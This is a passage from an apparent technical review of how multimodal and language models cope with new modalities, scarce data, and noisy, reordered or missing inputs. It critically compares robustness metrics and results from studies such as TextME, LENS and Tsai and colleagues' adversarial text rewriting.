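| 128 | 9.31 | 5.89 | 4.13 |
| 512 | 11.91 | 9.68 | 5.84 |
| 2,048 | 14.22 | 13.36 | 10.87 |
| 8,192 | 17.19 | 19.30 | 8.42 |
| 26,407 | 18.61 | 22.57 | 11.49 |

The projector trained from scratch first scored above 8.93 in the test at 2,048 molecules, which is 64 times 32. It may have passed 8.93 with fewer molecules, since the previous test was at 512. Its score fell back below 8.93 at 8,192 molecules. Each figure comes from a single run, so the factor of 64 is very uncertain.

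How much data SEMI saves also depends on what it is compared with. The shared projector with further training needed 512 molecules to match SEMI with 32, which is 16 times the data, but it overtook SEMI once there were thousands of examples. On satellite images, with one of the encoders, a projector trained from scratch needed only 128 captions to pass SEMI with 32.

The evidence that SEMI does better with very little data is stronger than the evidence for any single ratio. With 32 galaxy pictures and a mid-sized encoder, SEMI scored 220 on CIDEr, another measure of overlap between captions, while the best alternative scored 94. With 128 motion recordings, it scored 15.66 on BLEU. The best alternative, the shared projector with an ordinary adapter, needed 512 recordings to score 15.54.

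Both measures reward style as well as content, though. Many descriptions in the molecule dataset begin "The molecule is a" and mention "a role as a human metabolite". After 2,048 examples, SEMI wrongly described a molecule closely related to the neurotransmitter GABA as a glycerophospholipid, a type of fat, but its answer included the stock phrase about human metabolites.

A control that gives the model the wrong molecule's vector, like the swapped clips in the glove experiment, would show how much of the score depends on the molecule. Comparing projectors can't show this, because SEMI may be better at learning the caption style, the chemistry or both.

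İnce and colleagues removed parts of SEMI in tests with a smaller language model. Without the rotations, the score with 32 galaxy pictures fell from 137 to 25, so the artificial variety was important there. On satellite pictures, removing the rotations made little difference on average.

They also removed the text from the hypernetwork's input. The average score fell from about 174 to 150 on satellite pictures but rose from about 213 to 245 on galaxies, so the text helped the hypernetwork in the first case and apparently hindered it in the second. The later training still used captions even when the hypernetwork received no text.

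### Training on text alone

Captioned samples are expensive in fields such as medical imaging, so Hong and colleagues designed TextME to train a projector without them. The method relies on encoders such as CLIP, which have one branch for text and one for another modality. Training these encoders brings matching embeddings closer together than mismatched ones, but the text embeddings and those of the other modality remain in separate regions, a roughly constant distance apart.

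The gap for a modality m is the difference between the two averages:

```
gap_m = mean(embeddings of modality m) − mean(embeddings of text)
```

If the gap is constant, subtracting each group's average removes it. Suppose that in one dimension the captions average 1.0 and the recordings average 4.0. A caption about a barking dog has the value 1.5, and a recording of the dog has 4.4, so they are 2.9 apart. After subtraction, the values are 0.5 and 0.4, which are only 0.1 apart.

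A projector trained on the adjusted captions should therefore also work on adjusted recordings. During training, TextME computes a sentence's embedding with the encoder's text branch and subtracts the average text embedding. The projector learns to turn the result into the same sentence's embedding from Qwen3-Embedding, a language model made for producing embeddings. For a recording, TextME subtracts the average recording embedding from the recording's own embedding and passes the result to the projector.

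This shift resembles the one in the molecule experiments, but it can place inputs more precisely. The encoder's two branches were trained on matched pairs of recordings and captions, so after the shift each recording should lie near its own caption. Uni-Mol and Llama were never trained together on matched pairs, so shifting Uni-Mol's vectors only puts them in the right general area.

The encoder was already trained on pairs, so only the projector hasn't been trained on recordings. TextME also needs samples of the modality to calculate its average. Hong and colleagues used 100,000 text descriptions per modality to train the projector and 5,000 samples to estimate the averages, though these didn't need to be matched.

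TextME kept an average of 74.5% of the original encoders' performance. It did better at classification (89.2%) than at retrieval (65.3%), where the task is to find the one item that fits a query. Some of the scores appear below. The simple baseline matches the number of dimensions without learning a projector:

| Task | Original encoder | Simple baseline | TextME | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
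| Find a photograph from text (Flickr) | 77.70 | 0.04 | 51.66 | 66.5% |
| Find a molecule from text | 79.19 | 10.17 | 34.75 | 43.9% |
| Classify sounds (ESC) | 85.20 | 2.90 | 77.25 | 90.7% |
| Classify 3D objects (ModelNet40) | 67.75 | 0.81 | 70.86 | 104.6% |
| Classify X-rays (RSNA) | 52.64 | 26.36 | 46.59 | 88.5% |

The baseline scores close to zero on most tasks, so the learned projector clearly matters. On X-rays, however, the baseline alone keeps half of the original score. If we count only the score above the baseline, TextME keeps about 77% on X-rays instead of 88.5%, and about 36% on molecules instead of 43.9%.

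The method depends on the gap being the same for all content. If recordings of dogs lay 3 units from their captions and recordings of rain lay 5 units from theirs, no single subtraction would correct both. Hong and colleagues report that TextME worked better with encoders whose gap was more consistently at right angles to the differences in content. A shift in that direction does not change those differences.

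TextME can also connect modalities that were never paired in its training. Given a 3D object, it found the right image 10.3% of the time, compared with 5.7% for Ex-MCR, a method that uses paired data. Given a sound, it found the right image only 1.1% of the time, slightly less often than the two methods that use paired data.

All of this learning happens before the tests, which compare embeddings and involve no demonstrations or written answers from the language model. The results show that a recording can end up near the right sentence in a language model's embedding space. They don't show whether the model could then answer questions about the recording, and the weak results with Uni-Mol's vectors are a reason for caution about assuming it could.

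### Practising on invented kinds of image

Thermal pictures, depth maps and X-rays are easier in one respect, because a model that accepts photographs can already take them in. They are still difficult because their colours and brightness don't mean what they would in a photograph. Yellow, for example, may stand for heat or for closeness to the camera.

*Generalize LMMs to Versatile Visual Modalities via Fabricated Modality Synthesis* describes a way to train for this with ordinary photographs. A program turns a photograph grey, randomly changes its distribution of light and dark, and sometimes inverts it. It then recolours the picture with one of 22 colour maps and may add noise or blur. The picture still shows the same objects but in different colours, so a cat might be purple on a yellow floor.

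The researchers also invented a meaning for the colours and wrote it into the prompt as a legend. For the cat, purple might mark surfaces that absorb a certain kind of radiation. Because the legend is made up, the model can only learn it from the prompt.

The training tasks separate three things that a caption of a normal photograph mixes together. In some tasks, the model identifies what is in the scene, whatever its colours. In others, it describes only the visible colours and shapes, so it reports a purple cat as purple. In a third group, it receives the legend and explains what the colours mean. Training should therefore teach the model to recognise objects in strange colours and to apply a legend, while the prompt supplies the particular legend.

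The benchmark has six modalities: thermal pictures, depth maps and X-rays from an existing test set, and three that the researchers made from photographs. Across five models, the training raised scores by an average of 8.2% on perception tasks, which need no legend, and by 3.8% on understanding tasks, which include one. Models can therefore improve at recognising objects in unfamiliar kinds of image without a description. The two groups of tasks contain different questions, so the smaller gain on understanding doesn't mean the legend was useless.

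This evidence is somewhat indirect. Half of the modalities are altered photographs, which may resemble the training images more than a new sensor's output would. The real modalities were absent from this training, but the paper acknowledges that current models' earlier training data may have included other kinds of image.

A before-and-after comparison also doesn't show whether a model used the legend or relied on what it knew about thermal pictures. Reversing the legend so that yellow means cold would help separate the two. A model that uses the legend should then pick the other object as the warmer one.

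## How is brittleness measured when the input changes?

Most of the experiments so far report an average score for each condition. An average can stay the same while many individual answers change, and it can fall for reasons that have little to do with the new input. Researchers have proposed other measures, but each misses something, and some with the same name use different formulas.

### Scores before and after a change

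The simplest measure is the score under perturbation, s_p, which is a model's score after the input is changed. It shows how well the model does on the changed inputs but not whether the change lowered its score, because a model that scores 55% on damaged inputs may have scored 55% on clean ones too.

Retained performance takes the clean score, s_c, into account:

```
retained performance = s_p / s_c
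```

Qiu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models under Distribution Shift*, measure the share of performance lost, (s_c − s_p) / s_c, where s_c is the score on clean inputs and s_p is the score on perturbed inputs. They call this the MultiModal Impact score. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the model retains 75% of its performance and the impact score is 25%.

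This ratio flatters a model that was barely better than guessing. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions, so that guessing is right half the time:

| Model | Clean | Perturbed | Retained | Retained above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 54% | 90% | 40% |
| B | 90% | 78% | 87% | 70% |

Model A seems slightly more robust, but it has lost most of what it could do. The last column subtracts the guessing rate g from both scores:

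```
retained above guessing = (s_p − g) / (s_c − g)
```

The best choice of g is often higher than the score from random guessing. For PetFinder, it is the 28% scored by always giving the same answer. For the public recordings in the glove study, it is the 59.8% that a classifier scored from captions alone. The corrected ratio is unstable when the clean score is close to g. If g is 50% and accuracy falls from 52% to 51%, the model keeps half of its advantage over g, but one more correct answer in a hundred would restore the full advantage.

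This problem occurred when Tsai and colleagues tested several systems on PetFinder with the modalities in a different order. Three conventional methods for making a network robust had accuracies between 0.296 and 0.313, which they describe as close to random guessing. Yet the results table lists 0.70 to 0.75 for these methods in a column headed "Drop", which actually shows the share of accuracy retained. If we subtract the accuracy of a constant guess, the methods retain only about 11% to 24%.

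Another flaw in those shares is that they appear to use one reference score for all the methods instead of each method's own clean score, since dividing each method's accuracy by its share gives about 0.42 every time. Ranking the methods by share therefore gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy.

### The meanings of "effective robustness"

Tsai and colleagues call this ratio effective robustness, but the term originally had a different meaning. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) introduced it to separate robustness from general ability. In the paper's example, one classifier's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on a new set of pictures, while another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still more accurate on the new pictures, even though its accuracy fell further.

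They plotted accuracy on standard and shifted pictures for 78 ordinary models and fitted a trend line, β, after rescaling the accuracies. Effective robustness is a model's height above that line:

```
effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − β(accuracy on standard data)
```

Suppose the line predicts 70% for the first classifier and 79% for the second. Their effective robustness is then +5 and −3 points.

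The method needs many comparable models and a shift that produces a regular trend. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) gives examples of shifts that don't. The result can also depend on which standard test set is used. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) plots the same 49 models against two standard sets. A model may seem unusually robust only because the standard set is unlike its training data, which lowers the score the line predicts for it.

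*MultiBench* (2021), a benchmark for systems with several modalities, adapts the idea to increasing amounts of noise. *Robustness Analysis of Video-Language Models Against Visual and Language Perturbations* (2022) uses the related term "relative robustness" for retained performance. The four definitions are:

| Source | "Relative robustness" | "Effective robustness" |
|---|---|---|
| Taori and colleagues | Gain in shifted accuracy from an intervention | Shifted accuracy minus the trend line's prediction |
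| *MultiBench* | Area between the accuracy curves of a model and a simple baseline as noise rises | The same area, after moving the baseline's curve to the model's clean accuracy |
| *Robustness Analysis of Video-Language Models* | Retained performance | Not used |
| Tsai and colleagues | Score under perturbation | Share retained of a reference score |

A value of 0.05 would be a good result for effective robustness in the first row and a disastrous one in the last.

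### Comparing many prompts

A change of format has no natural "clean" version, since a sentence is no more original than a comma-separated row. Researchers therefore often compare scores across a set of formats. The format spread is the gap between the best and the worst:

```
format spread = highest score − lowest score
```

Sclar and colleagues built a search procedure, FormatSpread, to estimate the spread, which is the gap between a model's best and worst scores across prompt formats. Testing more formats can widen the spread but never narrow it, so a study that tests 500 formats will tend to report a larger spread than one that tests 10, even for the same model.

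The standard deviation across prompts uses every score, but it doesn't show how the scores are distributed. Suppose one model scores 80% in nine formats and 50% in a tenth, while another scores 68% in five formats and 86% in the other five. Both have a mean of 77% and a standard deviation of 9 points. The first model has a spread of 30 points but does poorly in only one format, while the second has a spread of 18 points and does poorly in half of them.

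Spread and loss can also differ. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions with typos, extra punctuation, added context and paraphrases. For Llama 3.1 8B, the worst paraphrase scored the same as the original wording on average, so the loss was 0.00 points. The spread from best to worst was 3.23 points because some paraphrases improved the score.

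If the purpose is to choose a model, the order of the models may matter more than their scores. Spearman's rank correlation compares two orders:

```
rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))
```

Here n is the number of models and d is the change in one model's rank. With six models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking gives a correlation of 0.94. If the top model falls to fourth and the three below it each move up one place, the correlation is 0.66.

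Romanou and colleagues found that a single perturbation changed the order of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Some of these changes may be trivial, since two nearly equal models can swap places by chance. But padding a prompt with quotation marks or line breaks gave average rank correlations of only 0.63 to 0.67 when the prompt had no demonstrations, so padding affected the order considerably. Rank correlation does not measure the size of a loss, and would still be 1 if all six models lost 20 points.

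All these comparisons assume that the prompts mean the same thing. Qiu and colleagues checked this with sentence embeddings and rejected any altered text that was too far from the original. Such a check can miss small changes of fact. For example, one of their alterations turns "an orange metal bowl strainer" into "an old orange metal bowl strainer", but the picture may not show that the strainer is old. Romanou and colleagues asked a language model whether each altered question kept the information it needed, and used human annotators for the riskiest changes. In 99.8% of the judged cases, the question kept that information.

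### Equal scores with different answers

None of these averages shows which items a model gets right. Suppose the shelter's model classifies four pets in two formats:

| Pet | Right answer | Sentence | Comma-separated row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | quickly | quickly | quickly |
| 2 | slowly | slowly | slowly |
| 3 | quickly | quickly | slowly |
| 4 | slowly | quickly | slowly |

Each format scores 75%, so the format spread is zero. The answers for pets 3 and 4 differ, so half the predictions flip:

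```
flip rate = items whose answer changes / all items = 2 / 4 = 50%
```

This is the highest flip rate possible at these scores. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves that the flip rate, which it calls churn, cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates, which here is 50% (25% plus 25%).

*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) compares successive versions of a prompt by counting recoveries (wrong answers that become right) and regressions (right answers that become wrong). The number of right answers changes by recoveries minus regressions, so accuracy stays the same when the two are equal, as in the example, which has one of each.

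Such cancelling is common when engineers compress models. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined 1,707 evaluations of compressed models and found 145 with exactly the same accuracy as the original. In half of those, at least 7.2% of the answers had switched between right and wrong. The highest share was 34%, on a test of only 198 questions. Compression caused these changes, not prompts, but an unchanged average hides both kinds.

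Counting only changes between right and wrong misses switches from one wrong answer to another. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) tested a question-answering system that searched a growing collection of documents. On one set of questions, the study found 40 clear changes of answer. In 35 of them, no answer before or after the change matched the reference, so these changes did not affect accuracy.

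The same study asked each question twice at each collection size, because a model may change its answer even when the input stays the same. Answers from the smallest and largest collections differed in meaning about 21% of the time, only about 10 percentage points more than repeated answers at the same size. Measuring flip rates without repeated runs can therefore make a format look more disruptive than it is.

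With more than two prompts, researchers summarise the flips in different ways. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) uses the share of prompts that give an item's most common answer:

```
consistency of an item = count of its most common answer / number of prompts
```

*Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) instead compares the answer to each paraphrase with the answer to a base prompt. This can give a very different impression from measuring consistency across all the prompts. If 11 of 12 prompts produce the same answer and the base prompt is the exception, consistency is 92%, but every paraphrase counts as a flip.

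*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) uses PromptSensiScore, the share of prompt pairs in which one prompt leads to a right answer and the other to a wrong one. It needs no base prompt. If 6 of 12 prompts lead to a right answer on an item, 36 of the 66 pairs differ, for a score of 0.55. If 11 do, the score is 0.17.

*Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), a study of medical questions, points out that a model can be highly consistent and systematically wrong. Variation in accuracy across prompts can miss inconsistent answers. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) explains that this variation is zero both for a model that always gives the same wrong answer and for one that gives a different wrong answer each time.

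### Separating the prompt from the item

A statistical model can show whether a format is bad in general or only for certain items. It divides each score into parts:

```
score of item i with prompt j = overall mean + item effect_i + prompt effect_j
                                + interaction_ij + run-to-run noise
```

The item effect is large if some items are hard with every prompt. The prompt effect is large if some prompts lower the score across all items. The interaction is large if different prompts suit different items.

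In the four-pet example, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the total variance is 0.1875. Pets 1 and 2 average 1 and pets 3 and 4 average 0.5, so the item variance is 0.0625, a third of the total. Both formats average 0.75, so the prompt variance is zero. The remaining two-thirds is interaction between item and prompt, mixed with any run-to-run noise. A spread of zero between formats therefore rules out a general effect of the prompt, but not one that varies by item.

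The distinction affects the remedy. If one format is worse for every pet, the shelter should stop using it. If the variance is all interaction, no format is better overall, and the shelter might combine the answers from several.

Romanou and colleagues use a simpler division into two parts:

```
total variance = variance between items' average scores
                 + average variance within an item across prompts
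```

Their brittleness score is the second part divided by the total, and for the four pets it is 67%. The second part combines the prompt effect, the interaction and the noise. Because they ran each prompt once, they treat it as an upper limit on the effect of prompts.

Because the score is a share of variance, it can be high even for a model that rarely changes its answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in two formats and makes a single mistake, in one format only. Its accuracy is 99.5% and its answer flips on one question in a hundred, but its brittleness score is about 50%. Romanou and colleagues give a similar explanation for high scores on some benchmarks, where models are now so accurate that little other variance remains.

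The division also shows what a larger test can fix. Averaging over I items, J prompts and R repeated runs gives a mean score with this error variance:

```
item variance / I + prompt variance / J + interaction variance / (I × J)
                  + noise variance / (I × J × R)
```

A test with ten thousand items and one prompt has almost no error from the choice of items, but all the variance from the choice of prompt remains. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates these two random sources of error from deliberate choices such as the model, the scoring method and the temperature (which controls how random the output is). More items or prompts won't average out the effect of those choices, so researchers have to vary them or report how much they matter.

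### Controls that separate content from form

Flip rates and variances measure how much an answer depends on format, but they don't show whether the model uses the content. To test that, researchers need control conditions, in which they destroy the informative part of the prompt, leave everything else in place, and see whether the score falls.

The simplest control is to add noise to the input. *Analyzing Modality Robustness in Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (Hazarika, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested five systems that judge a speaker's feelings from words, voice and face. For 30% of the test items, the vector for the words was either set to zero or altered with random noise. On the MOSI dataset, the MISA system started with an F1 score of 82.4, a measure that penalises both missed and false detections. It lost 11.5 points with zeros and 11.7 with noise. These losses are averaged over all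 the items, so the loss on the altered ones must have been roughly three times as large.

Hazarika and colleagues then trained the systems on both kinds of damage, which showed that the two controls aren't interchangeable. On the larger MOSEI dataset, noise had lowered MISA's score by 8.36 points before this training but lowered it by only 0.19 afterward, while the drop from zeros hardly changed (8.45 to 8.26). Added noise doesn't remove the original vector, and the system had apparently learned to use that vector despite the noise. A small drop under added noise therefore doesn't prove that a model ignores an input.

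Shuffling avoids unnatural values by giving each item the real data of another, as in the swapped glove recordings. *Perceptual Score* (2021) measures a model's reliance on a modality this way:

```
perceptual score = accuracy with the real data − average accuracy with shuffled data
```

Shuffling also creates combinations that never occur in reality, such as a photograph of a dog beside a description of a cat. Accuracy may fall because the inputs contradict each other, not only because information is missing. *SHAPE* (2022) shows that the score partly measures how closely the modalities are related in the dataset. It therefore separates swaps between items with the same answer from swaps between items with different answers, because the effects of the two can cancel out.

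A false description, such as a reversed colour legend, allows a more precise test, because a model that relies on it should make particular mistakes. If the shelter swaps the column names "age" and "adoption fee", a model that uses the names should treat an expensive kitten as an old cat. But a model might also infer that the names are wrong, since a cat can't be 900 months old, and correct them. Its answers would then look the same as those of a model that ignores the names.

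Researchers can alter the answers in the demonstrations instead of the inputs. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) replaced the right answers with random ones and found that performance dropped only marginally. With two possible answers, though, a random choice is still right half the time, so random answers weaken the evidence in the prompt without reversing it.

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) adds anonymous labels such as letters or symbols. If X stands for "quickly" and Y for "slowly", the labels no longer hint at the task, and the model can learn what they mean only from the demonstrations. Random answers keep the familiar words but break their link to the inputs. Comparing results under the two conditions helps to separate recognising a known task from learning a new one.

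The result may still depend on the measure. According to *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), random labels lowered the probability models gave the right answer. If the right answer is "quickly" and its probability falls from 95% to 60%, the model still predicts it, so accuracy doesn't change.

### When the modalities themselves change

The measures so far compare versions of one input. McKinzie, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *On Robustness in Multimodal Learning*, proposed a framework for systems that train on some modalities and then receive others. Let p(M_E; M_T) be the score when a system learns from labelled examples with the modalities M_T and is tested on the modalities M_E. For each M_T, they report two numbers:

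```
performance = average of p(M_E; M_T) over all choices of M_E
robustness  = lowest p(M_E; M_T) over all choices of M_E
```

They also report these numbers separately for tests with fewer modalities than in training, tests with more, and tests with entirely different ones. Three modalities allow 49 combinations of training and test sets. Thirteen of them fall outside these groups and count only in the overall result. In seven of the thirteen, the training and test modalities are identical. In the other six, they partly overlap, as when a system trains on sound and video and is tested on video and text.

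Their main experiment used AudioSet, a collection of videos labelled with 527 kinds of sound. The modalities were the soundtrack, the pictures and the video's title. One type of system had learned to place matching modalities close together (contrastive training), and another had learned to fill in hidden parts of its input (masked training). These are their scores after fine-tuning, averaged over the training sets, where a perfect system would score 100:

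| Modalities in the test | Contrastive, average | Contrastive, worst | Masked, average | Masked, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 29.9 | 13.8 | 20.0 | 1.3 |
| Some missing | 31.2 | 23.6 | 21.4 | 10.0 |
| Some added | 38.1 | 37.4 | 30.8 | 30.3 |
| All different | 15.1 | 13.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

Extra modalities did not lower scores, but a complete change of modality roughly halved the contrastive systems' average score and reduced the masked systems' average to almost zero. Both types had already trained on all three modalities without labels, so none was wholly unseen.

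The worst score reflects both how little information the test input contains and how poorly the system handles modalities that differ from those in training. Only about a quarter of the training titles mention the labelled sound, so a system tested on titles alone would do poorly however it had been trained. A fairer reference is p(M_E; M_E), the score of a system trained on the same modalities it is tested on. McKinzie and colleagues describe this as the ideal for missing modalities, but their robustness formula doesn't include it.

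Scoring the groups separately helps in judging remedies. McKinzie and colleagues trained the contrastive system to give the same answer from its unlabelled modalities as from its labelled ones. Its worst score over all combinations rose from 13.8 to 21.9, but its worst score with some modalities missing fell slightly, from 23.6 to 22.4. Readers could not have seen that drop from the overall figure alone.

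### When users' prompts drift

Even if the modality stays the same, people gradually change what they ask and how they ask it. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) present LENS, a framework for measuring this drift and its effect on model performance, in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*. They used WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with OpenAI models, and kept the opening prompts and replies of 479,000 conversations classified as English.

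They divided the prompts by time, by user group (how early people joined and how often they wrote) and by place. This gave 192 pairings of a training set with test prompts from a different period, group or region. They fine-tuned three base models on each of 27 training sets, for 81 models in total. For comparison, they trained an "oracle" model for each test on prompts from the same source as the test prompts. For each pairing, the fine-tuned model and the oracle answered 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o chose the better reply.

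To measure the shift itself, they relied mainly on MAUVE, which compares how two collections of text are distributed in an embedding space. A score near 1 means the collections are alike, and a score near 0 means they are very different. Random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96. These are the averages over the three base models:

| Prompts differ by | MAUVE | Lost to oracle | Beat oracle | Tied |
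|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The paper's headline figure, a "73% average loss", means that the models lost 73% of their comparisons with the oracle, not that their accuracy fell by 73%. If the judge always picks the better reply, even a small difference in quality could produce a high loss rate. For time, the models won almost as often as they lost.

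The size of the shift is also a poor predictor of how much performance drops. User groups differ least according to MAUVE, but the models lost nearly twice as often there as they did across time. The study design may be part of the reason. For time, the oracle's training period includes all of the other model's, so the two learn from similar prompts, whereas for user groups and places the training data come from separate sources. Within the time comparisons, the measured shift and the loss rate both grew with the time between training and testing, which is better evidence that the two are connected.

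LENS can't separate changes in content from changes in form, because real prompts change in both. In a sample that Seegmiller and Preum read themselves, later prompts were longer and had more explicit formatting instructions, and frequent users often reused templates. One of their examples from Paris is in French, although they had kept only conversations classified as English, so some of the shift between places may be a change of language.

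## What happens when the description is noisy, reordered or incomplete?

Users' prompts usually change gradually, but a description can also lose half its content at once, when a camera fails or somebody leaves a form unfinished. Tsai and colleagues ran an early test of damaged descriptions in *Enhance Modality Robustness in Text-Centric Multimodal Alignment with Adversarial Prompting*, first released in August 2024. They reused TAMML's three datasets and its main steps, but unlike in TAMML, the classifier saw every modality in training, and they introduced the damage afterwards.

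### Three kinds of damage

In the noise condition, the researchers added random noise to photographs at five levels from 10% to 90%. They also deleted words from the written descriptions with a probability of 10% to 50%, and deleted table columns with a probability of 10% to 90%. One damaged description of a dog includes the words "He recovering but special care skin which hair to Vet".

The reordering condition kept all the content, and its results are averaged over every order of the modalities. The last condition removed modalities at random, and its results are averaged over the combinations.

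The researchers compared the text-based system with Kosmos-2 and Flamingo, which had no special training for damaged input. They also tested three conventional methods that work on embeddings. One trains the classifier with random noise. Another uses dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. The third is adversarial training, which alters each training input in the direction that most increases the classifier's error.

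### Training on harmful rewrites

Tsai and colleagues' own method applies the adversarial idea to text. A language model first paraphrases a description or adds meaningless characters, such as line breaks and extra question marks. It then follows an instruction from a prepared set, which may tell it to add noise, drop important information or change the order. It also receives the right answer, so that it can push the text towards the opposite one:

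```
damaged text = LLM(altered text, instruction, right answer, temperature)
```

Suppose a healthy kitten found a home quickly. The rewrite of its description might omit its age and dwell on the cost of vaccinations. The classifier trains on such rewrites, presumably with the original answer, so it learns to rely on the evidence that remains.

If a rewrite makes the kitten seriously ill but the label stays "quickly", the method teaches the classifier to disregard illness. Tsai and colleagues do not report checking how often rewrites changed the facts this much. Adoption speed has five classes, so it is also unclear what the "opposite" answer is for a pet in the middle class.

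### Results on PetFinder

These are the PetFinder results for reordered and missing modalities. The retained shares come from the paper's misnamed "Drop" column, and the "above guessing" columns subtract the 28% that a constant guess would score:

| System | Reordered: accuracy | Retained | Above guessing | Missing: accuracy | Retained | Above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos-2 | 0.371 | 88.3% | 65% | 0.302 | 71.9% | 16% |
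| Flamingo | 0.374 | 89.0% | 67% | 0.310 | 73.8% | 21% |
| Embeddings, noise | 0.296 | 70.4% | 11% | 0.323 | 76.9% | 31% |
| Embeddings, dropout | 0.313 | 74.5% | 24% | 0.310 | 73.8% | 21% |
| Embeddings, adversarial | 0.302 | 71.9% | 16% | 0.330 | 78.5% | 36% |
| Text, untreated | 0.386 | 91.9% | 76% | 0.362 | 86.1% | 59% |
| Text, random rewrites | 0.390 | 92.8% | 79% | 0.370 | 88.1% | 64% |
| Text, harmful rewrites | 0.397 | 94.5% | 84% | 0.378 | 90.0% | 70% |

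After the correction, the best system loses 30% rather than 10% of its advantage over a constant guess when modalities are missing. The text systems still perform much better than the others, and the gap grows.

No text system in the table reached the shared reference accuracy of about 0.42. Tsai's dissertation, *Generalizing Large Language Model Usability Across Resource-Constrained*, reports that the full method has an accuracy of 0.397 on both undamaged and reordered inputs. When modalities are missing, the method keeps 84% of the advantage over guessing that it has on undamaged inputs.

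The noise results are harder to interpret. The paper reports that the full method lost 11.3% under noise, compared with 15.2% for robust training and 28.5% for Kosmos-2 and Flamingo. Elsewhere it gives the full method an average accuracy of 0.403 under noise, 4% below the reference. Perhaps the 11.3% describes the highest noise level and the 0.403 averages all five. But that wouldn't explain why 0.403 is slightly higher than the clean score of 0.397, since noise is unlikely to have improved accuracy.

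### Does conversion to text make a system fragile?

The paper concludes that text conversion is less robust than other robust training techniques. It suggests this is because a captioning model may write nearly the same caption for different pictures, which leaves the classifier with little variety to learn from.

The PetFinder table suggests the opposite. Untreated text scored 0.386 under reordering, against 0.374 for the best of the other methods. With missing modalities, the scores were 0.362 and 0.330. Untreated text also did best on Airbnb and Avito, except when modalities were missing on Airbnb, where its error was 0.309, against 0.308 for adversarial training on embeddings.

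The claim holds better for a system without the summary and reasoning steps, which "untreated" text still goes through. When Tsai and colleagues removed those steps too, accuracy with missing modalities fell to 0.302, below all three robust training methods. So conversion alone is fragile when a modality is missing, and the language model's later steps compensate for this. Under noise, conversion alone scored 0.334, compared with 0.366 with those steps included. The paper reports the other methods' noise results only as percentage losses and curves, so the claim is difficult to test for noise.

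Reordering is also an easy test for text because the language model merges the inputs into one summary before the classifier receives them, which probably removes much of the original order. Without this step, a classifier that takes a photograph's vector in one position and a table's in another receives swapped vectors in the wrong positions. Training with noise or dropout doesn't prepare it for a swap, and the paper predicted that these methods would fail.

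Training on harmful rewrites of the text raised accuracy over training on unaltered text by 0.011 under reordering, 0.016 with missing modalities and 0.037 under noise. Random rewrites gave a third to a half of the gain under reordering and with missing modalities. Training on harmful rewrites also used up to ten times as many iterations as regular training, which may explain part of the remaining gain.

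The dissertation also tested classifiers on a different kind of rewriting from the one they were trained on. A classifier trained on harmful rewrites had an accuracy of 0.391 on random ones, and one trained on random rewrites had an accuracy of 0.384 on harmful ones. A classifier trained on neither scored 0.383 under both together. These differences are tiny, and each accuracy would have a standard error of about 0.004 even if the test had included all 13,453 listings.

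### One damaged input or all of them

The dissertation also reports tests with one modality damaged at a time, using heavy noise in the photographs, deleted columns in the table or random insertions in the text. Accuracy fell from 0.397 to 0.385 with damaged photographs, 0.392 with damaged text and 0.394 with a damaged table. With all three damaged, it fell to 0.327. Without adversarial training, it was 0.293 under the same damage, barely above the constant guess.

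The loss is probably small because the inputs overlap. A cat's colour appears in both its table row and its photograph, and its age may be in both the row and the write-up. But the loss could also be small because the classifier hardly used the damaged input in the first place.

Results for TAMML without adversarial training suggest that photographs, text and tables each carried some useful information, much of it also available from the other two. A classifier trained on all three modalities scored 0.395 when it received all three and between 0.377 and 0.382 when one was missing. With only one, it scored 0.356 from photographs, 0.349 from text and 0.338 from tables.

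### What the repaired descriptions contain

Tsai and colleagues credit part of this robustness to the language model's ability to repair descriptions. Their clearest example is Filo, a six-year-old dog whose table row had lost the entries for colour and fur length. The model took both details from the caption of Filo's photograph, which mentioned a light brown, short coat, and included them in its summary.

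In the same example, the repair was less successful for Filo's health condition, which the paper lists among the recovered facts. The deleted column said "Healthy", but the summary follows the write-up and says that Filo is still having wounds treated. The write-up may be more accurate, but a classifier trained on the column would receive a different fact from the one that was deleted.

The other example is Jack Jack, a three-year-old Chihuahua whose description had lost many of its words. The table was intact and listed a minor injury. The repaired description says, "Despite a minor injury, he is in good health". It also invites adopters to get in touch by WhatsApp, which doesn't appear in the input shown in the paper. The invitation may have come from the demonstration in the prompt or from the model's general knowledge of how pet listings end.

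Such errors are easy to miss because the repaired text is fluent. According to the dissertation's commentary on this example, Jack Jack is a domestic shorthair cat and the repaired text is consistent with that breed.

The prompts conflict on how to handle missing information. The summary prompt tells the model to leave out unknown values and to avoid "fabricating or inventing any content". The prompt for rewriting Airbnb photographs in the style of a table says "you must include each column" and, where a column has set options, requires the model to choose one. The first column is how quickly the host answers enquiries, which a photograph of a bedroom can't show, so a model that obeys the prompt has to make it up.

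Neither source reports how many repairs were correct, and we can't estimate a success rate from two selected examples. Later researchers measured what models do when evidence is missing altogether.

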